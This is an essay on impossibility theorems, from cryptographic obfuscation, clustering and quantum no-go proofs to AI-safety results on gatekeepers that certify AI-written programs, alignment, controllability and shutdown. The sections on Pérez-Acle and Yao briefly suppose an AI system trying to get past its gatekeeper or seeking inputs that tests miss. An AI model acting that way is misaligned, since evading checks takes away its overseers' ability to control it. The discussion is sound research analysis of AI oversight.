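Barak and his colleagues proved that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program except what someone could learn by trying inputs. Their proof starts with two small programs. The first returns a secret password if it receives a secret input, and otherwise returns 0. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on the same secret input, and reports whether the password comes out. Someone with the code of both can run the second on the first and confirm that the password comes out, however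 scrambled the code is. Someone who can only try inputs has no code to give the second program and almost certainly won't guess the secret input, so they can't tell the first program from one that always returns 0. Barak and his colleagues then combined the two into a single program that no obfuscator can protect.

The same paper proposed a weaker definition. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart in a reasonable amount of time. Its use wasn't obvious, since it doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. But in 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a way to build such an obfuscator, and Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to derive many cryptographic tools from one, so those tools didn't require the strict definition. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai based a construction on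 assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years.

### Three conditions on clustering

Clustering methods sort points into groups using the distances between them. Jon Kleinberg proposed three reasonable-looking conditions in 2002:

- *Scale invariance.* Measuring in miles instead of kilometres doesn't change the groups.
- *Richness.* For every way of grouping the points, there are some distances that produce it.
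- *Consistency.* If points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

No method meets all three. By richness, some set of distances puts all the points in one group, and another puts each point in its own group. We can scale down the second set until every distance is smaller than the corresponding distance in the first, and by scale invariance the points are still all separate. But we can also get these distances from the first set by moving points in the same group closer together, so by consistency the points should all be in one group, which is a contradiction.

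Consistency is less reasonable than it looks. Suppose a method puts 40 villages, spread evenly over an island, into one group. The 20 northern villages then move to within a kilometre of each other, the 20 southern ones do the same, and the distances between north and south don't change. No distance has grown, so consistency requires the method to keep all 40 villages together, even though they now clearly form two groups.

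Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David (2008) applied similar conditions to a score for how good a grouping is. Their version of consistency requires only that such a move never lower the score of the original grouping. On the island, the single group's score can stay the same while the score for dividing north from south rises above it. They showed that several practical scores meet all their conditions. Kleinberg's proof was correct, but it did not rule out most of what people wanted from clustering.

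### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists suspected that hidden variables, facts missing from the theory, determine each result. In 1932, John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule this out.

His proof assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even when nobody can measure the two together. This is true in quantum mechanics. For example, an electron's spin measured in either of two perpendicular directions is +1 or −1 in suitable units. The sum of the two is also measurable, and always gives about +1.41 or −1.41. If an electron is certain to give +1 in the first direction, its spin in the second averages 0, and the sum gives +1.41 about 85 per cent of the time. The sum therefore averages 1, which equals 1 + 0.

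Von Neumann applied the same rule to hidden variables. If hidden variables fix every result, each average is a single value, and under the rule these values have to add up too. But no combination of +1 and −1 adds up to 1.41, so he concluded that there could be no such variables.

The philosopher Grete Hermann objected to this premise in 1935, and David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables in 1952. In a 1966 paper, John Bell explained why the premise was unreasonable. Measuring the sum requires arranging the apparatus differently, so its result need not equal the sum of two results from other experiments. Some historians now think von Neumann claimed less than his readers supposed.

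Bell's own theorem of 1964 replaced this premise with the assumption that a measurement in one place can't instantly affect a result far away, which physicists cared about for other reasons. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) notes that the same paper also discusses why the earlier proofs fell far short of their claims. Bohm's theory is compatible with Bell's theorem because it allows instant effects at a distance.

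### Which assumption should go?

Physicists call results like these no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines one as a proof that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions. At least one assumption must then be given up, but logic doesn't determine which one.

The philosopher Radin Dardashti examined this choice in *No-go theorems: What are they good for?* (2021). A no-go theorem usually combines a goal, some physical assumptions and a mathematical framework. Physicists have often concluded that the goal is impossible, but Dardashti argues that the theorem alone doesn't justify this, because the fault may lie in the framework. In 1967, for example, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that physicists could combine the symmetries of space and time with those of particles only in a trivial way. They represented symmetries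 with one kind of algebra. Others later used a more general kind and found a non-trivial combination, called supersymmetry. Experiments have so far found no sign of supersymmetry in nature, so a way around a theorem can be mathematically sound and still not describe the world.

Some philosophers take Haag's theorem to mean that physicists have no way to model interactions between quantum fields. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) argues that many no-go theorems, including Haag's, are valuable because they give modellers concrete guidance on other ways to reach their goal. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, writes that physicists have a "love-hate relationship" with no-go theorems because they narrow down the options.

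But people who treat every impossibility theorem as helpful guidance have no way to recognise a bad one. They also need to know when a goal really is out of reach. Four questions help with both.

A problem was badly posed if the premise that causes the conflict has no independent support. A bank wants its computers to agree whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about agreement, so that premise has independent support. The premise that hidden values add up across different experiments was needed only to complete the proof. Kleinberg's consistency is in between, because it expresses a sensible idea but demands too much in some cases.

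An impossibility theorem is a more useful guide when dropping or weakening one of its premises allows a construction. Letting computers toss coins and weakening the definition of obfuscation both led to working designs or at least detailed proposals. The answer can change over time, since twelve years passed before anyone proposed a general construction for the weaker definition of obfuscation.

*Does the limit still hold when the formalism changes?* Kleinberg's conflict disappears when the conditions apply to scores. The limit on agreement still holds when computers communicate through shared memory instead of messages, which suggests that it comes from the task. Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, supports the complaint that some quantum no-go theorems rely too heavily on the standard framework, but argues that Gisin's theorem does not. *Demolishing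 prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) points out that some of these theorems can be stated without assuming any particular theory, referring only to measurements and the relations between them. Such a theorem would still apply if another theory replaced quantum mechanics.

*Does it bind systems that people could build?* Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some striking quantum theorems lose their significance when the question is which classical systems people can build to reproduce quantum statistics. For example, two ordinary computers imitating distant particles can send each other messages. A limit may also apply only to machines with unlimited memory, or to inputs that almost never occur.

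An impossibility theorem can meet one criterion for progress and fail another. The strict definition of obfuscation was a natural goal, and the proof that it can't be met in general left room for a weaker definition that is still useful.

### Five sources of impossibility in AI

Brcic and Yampolskiy trace impossibility results about AI to five mechanisms. They think most of them come from a mismatch in size, such as between limited experience and the unlimited number of theories that fit it. The last column of the table gives one way to change the premises in each example.

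| Mechanism | Where the limit comes from | Example | A way to change the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A finite procedure has to settle too many questions | Rice's theorem on checking programs | Check only a restricted type of program |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Working out preferences from behaviour | Add other evidence or assumptions |
| Induction | Many theories fit the same experience | "No free lunch" theorems | Assume that some patterns are more likely than others |
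| Trade-offs | Several aims can't all reach their maximum | Arrow's theorem on voting | Decide which aim to relax |
| Intractability | The computation takes too much time or memory | Some functions need enormous shallow neural networks | Use deeper networks |

Impossibility results limit designers to very different degrees. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. In such a world, a thousand sunny mornings would be no evidence about the next one. Nobody has an independent reason to believe that all problems are equally likely, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some methods do better once problems have more structure. The theorems show that learning needs assumptions, which leaves open the possibility of learning about human values.

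The limit on inferring preferences from behaviour is harder to avoid. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. More games of the same kind won't necessarily settle which. An observer has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and will infer the wrong preferences if that assumption is wrong. Such assumptions are available, but the theorem shows that the observer can't get them from data on behaviour.

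The survey also mixes proofs and conjectures. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark about a quarter of the 44 entries in their table as having no rigorous proof. One is the uncontrollability of AI, with a note that the argument holds "under degenerate conditions". They offer only proof sketches for their three new results, and they conclude that the deductive results rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, which is a much weaker claim than that no safe AI can exist.

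### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The main theorem is that the two rulebooks can't both be complete and correct for any one of three rules: never perform a forbidden action, never let the published output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually.

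For the rule against a forbidden action, the proof uses a program that misbehaves only if some other computation stops, as does Nayebi's result about checking agents. If the gatekeeper had evidence for every safe program of this kind, it could solve the halting problem. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and misbehaves if it finds one. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to find out whether such a number exists, so no gatekeeper can currently certify this program.

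Unsafe programs are easier to identify, because the gatekeeper can run one until it performs the forbidden action and keep the record as evidence. When the rule is that a program must not leak a secret, even a violation can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a 7 immediately if the secret is 0, but only after some other computation stops if the secret is 1. An observer who ignores timing sees different outputs for the two secrets exactly when that computation never stops, and no finite record can show that it never stops.

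Pérez-Acle also shows that a longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. For any correct rulebook for permitted programs, we can write a program, only slightly longer than the rulebook, that searches it for evidence that the program itself is safe. If the program finds that evidence, it performs the forbidden action. A correct rulebook can't contain the evidence, since the program would then be unsafe. So the program searches forever, which means it is safe but missing from the rulebook.

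These arguments are standard and sound, and the result does fairly well on the four questions. People want a gatekeeper's decisions to be correct and have good reason to want evidence they can check. The premise they can most easily give up is completeness. A gatekeeper might admit only programs that contain no instruction for the forbidden action. It would reject some harmless programs, such as one that contains the instruction but never executes it, but most operators could accept that. Pérez-Acle describes this as a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse, with freedom to decide either way about the rest.

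The limit doesn't depend on the programming language, as long as the language can express any computation. Real computers are finite, and if the rules cover only a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program. But part of the limit remains, because any checker that is always right must run for almost the whole million steps on some programs.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some built to defeat the checker, Pérez-Acle found that the limit comes more from deliberately difficult programs than from typical ones. This is reassuring about an assistant that writes ordinary code, but less so about one trying to get past its gatekeeper. The paper does not claim that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless.

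### A proof that breaks

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that aligning AI through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction, and it presents five "pillars of impossibility" as proof. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Yao said a computer-checked version of the main theorems was still in progress.

The first main claim is that robustly safe neural networks have measure zero among all parameter settings. A set of measure zero takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a page, so a randomly chosen setting has probability zero of being in it.

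The proof fails at its last step, and we can see why with a simpler machine. Suppose a car has one adjustable number, the distance at which it starts to brake. It stops in time if this distance is at least 10 metres, and we call a setting robustly safe if it leaves a margin of at least 1 metre. Every setting from 11 metres up is then robustly safe. At 15 metres, for example, the designers can change the setting slightly in either direction and the car is still safe. So the safe settings form a range of positive length.

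Yao starts from a robustly safe network, changes its parameters in the direction that reduces the safety margin, and concludes that there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close by. That is right for a network exactly at the limit, like the car at 11 metres, so the argument shows at most that the boundary of the safe region is thin. If the margin is larger than required, a small enough change keeps it above the requirement, because the margin varies continuously with the parameters, as Yao states in the proof. The car at 15 metres becomes unsafe by this standard only after its setting has changed by more than 4 metres.

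Yao's own experiment doesn't fit the conclusion well either. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. That is a looser definition of safety than the theorem's, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. But it shows that safe policies are rare under the looser definition, and if they had measure zero, random sampling should find none. The error also affects two later theorems, one of which assumes that the safe set has measure zero and the other that it is even thinner.

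Another part of Yao's argument relies on the number of possible behaviours. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 65,536 possible ways to respond to all the combinations, and Yao assumes that only one of them is safe. But any fully specified task also has only one correct behaviour. For example, only one of the 65,536 correctly reports whether an even number of the inputs are "yes", and a beginner can program it in a minute. In a 2019 interview for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Christiano made the same point about tax software. Very few of all possible programs can do someone's taxes, yet programmers manage to write them. Yao's assumption that only one behaviour is safe also has little independent support, since most jobs can be done safely in many ways.

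One of the pillars is sound. Yao shows that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe on every input is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is always true. The argument is standard and applies to the hardest cases, and it requires the check to distinguish a perfect policy from one that fails on a single input.

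Higher failure rates are easier to detect. If a policy fails at least 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it passes 300 random tests is below 5 per cent. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion with the same confidence, testers would need about 3 billion tests, all drawn from the conditions the system will face. Yao replies that a capable system with the wrong goals will look for the rare cases that random tests miss. This is a serious objection to relying on averages, but it doesn't make safety impossible, because designers can restrict the system to a form that is easier to check.

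### Limits as warnings

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody has established whether highly capable AI can be controlled, although computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it. After reviewing evidence from several fields, he concludes that the problem can't be fully solved and that people can hope only for "safer AI". He doesn't consider that good enough when a single failure could be an existential catastrophe.

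Yampolskiy is right that a problem may be unsolvable even if no one has proved it impossible. Searching for limits can also save effort, as it did for people trying to agree over unreliable networks. But the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it's impossible. For many problems, the only known way to prove that a solution exists is to produce one. Mathematicians looked for a fast, certain way to recognise prime numbers for decades without knowing whether there was one, until three computer scientists in India found it in 2002.

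Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible". The word can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that", which is how Yudkowsky said he had always used it. Yudkowsky added that a claim of theoretical impossibility covers every possible mind design, so a single counterexample refutes it. Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense, but the survey he later wrote with Brcic still marks the uncontrollability of AI as lacking a rigorous proof.

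Yampolskiy's view works better as advice about what to promise. Theorems about checking programs are a good reason to distrust any claim to have a method that certifies every AI system. But they don't rule out certifying particular systems, and Yampolskiy himself says that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses can be fully verified and controlled. It is still an open question how capable an AI can be if its design is restricted so that it can be verified and controlled too.

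Recent theorems don't settle whether an impossibility result is progress or a sign that the problem was badly posed. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports a result by Ayushi Agarwal that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that can run any program has a non-trivial alignment property. For simpler neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Sarah Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their result applies to filters that people could build, so it is closer to practice than a theorem about unlimited computation, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have this property.

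Großmann concludes that alignment can't be guaranteed in open-ended conditions, but acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems may be solvable. He cites Yao only for the result on checking policies, which is the part of that paper that holds up.

Großmann's more basic objection is that alignment is not a well-defined problem. People disagree about values, their values change, and AI systems may cause some of those changes. If people decide what counts as misaligned only after something has gone wrong, they can explain any bad outcome as misalignment and never test the explanation. He therefore wants safety to be a continuing process of monitoring and adjustment.

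This objection has less force against the shutdown problem than against alignment in general, because checking whether somebody pressed a button doesn't require a theory of human values. The difficulty returns when conditions mention manipulation, or when someone has to choose what a safe shutdown should include. A precise problem can help even if its first definition is wrong, because people can see which term they disagree about.

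### Christiano's remark about clean problems

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano says that if someone generated algorithm problems at random, many would be impossible, many of the rest would take a year of effort, and many of those left over would take ten or a hundred years. He says a society rarely works on a very clean problem for ten years and still finds it really hard, and gives factoring large numbers as an exception. This is more cautious than the rule people sometimes credit to him, that researchers either solve a clean problem within about ten years or prove it impossible. AI Impacts' summary of the interview mentions 100 years, not ten.

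Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that alignment isn't very hard. If it is very hard, he expects that to be because all the clean versions of the problem are impossible to solve. Messier versions are less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a lot of work. On this view, an impossibility theorem for a clean version is a sign that the real problem is messier.

He also says it would not necessarily be "that damning" to learn that no method could reliably align an AI of any level of sophistication, because another method might work almost all the time. He would want to know how large the gap was. His view fits the history of agreement among computers, where giving up certainty about when they would finish did little harm. It fits less well if a rare failure would be irreversible, as Yampolskiy fears.

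The remark is a researcher's impression, and nobody seems to have tested it on a fair sample of problems. Since at least the 1970s, computer scientists have looked for a fast way to tell whether any two networks have the same structure, without finding one or proving that none exists. The rule also concerns problems that many people have worked on, so we can infer little about how hard the shutdown problem is from the eleven years since Soares and colleagues stated it.

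Christiano still thinks the clean version is worth working on. In his essay *My research methodology*, he looks for training methods that would avoid serious misalignment even in the worst case, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He accepts that this may be impossible, but if it is possible, researchers could make progress faster than by studying the details of each kind of network.

In the interview, he gives another reason for wanting strong negative results. Developers who expect trial and error to be enough may ignore a vague worry that it won't work. A convincing argument that it can't work would be much harder to ignore, and would give people who understood it a reason not to build the system. A flawed proof can have the opposite effect, since developers who find the error may become less willing to listen to a sound proof.

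### When definitions come too early

A common complaint about this style of research is that people write down definitions before they understand the subject, then spend years working out the consequences of the wrong definitions. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* makes this complaint about physics, objecting to attempts to prove negative results about quantum mechanics without a deeper understanding of what exists according to the theory.

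Kleinberg's theorem partly supports this view. He stated conditions for clustering methods, when it might have been better to ask what makes a grouping good. But Ackerman and Ben-David found their formulation by examining his, and it took them six years. Barak and his colleagues proposed the more useful definition in the same paper that ruled out the stricter one. In both cases, the mistake in the early definition did little harm because people treated the definition as something they could change.

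The harm is greater if people stop questioning the premises. Von Neumann's book stated its assumptions openly, so Hermann could identify the weak one within three years. Few physicists read her objection, and many kept citing the proof as having ruled out hidden variables until Bell refuted it in 1966.
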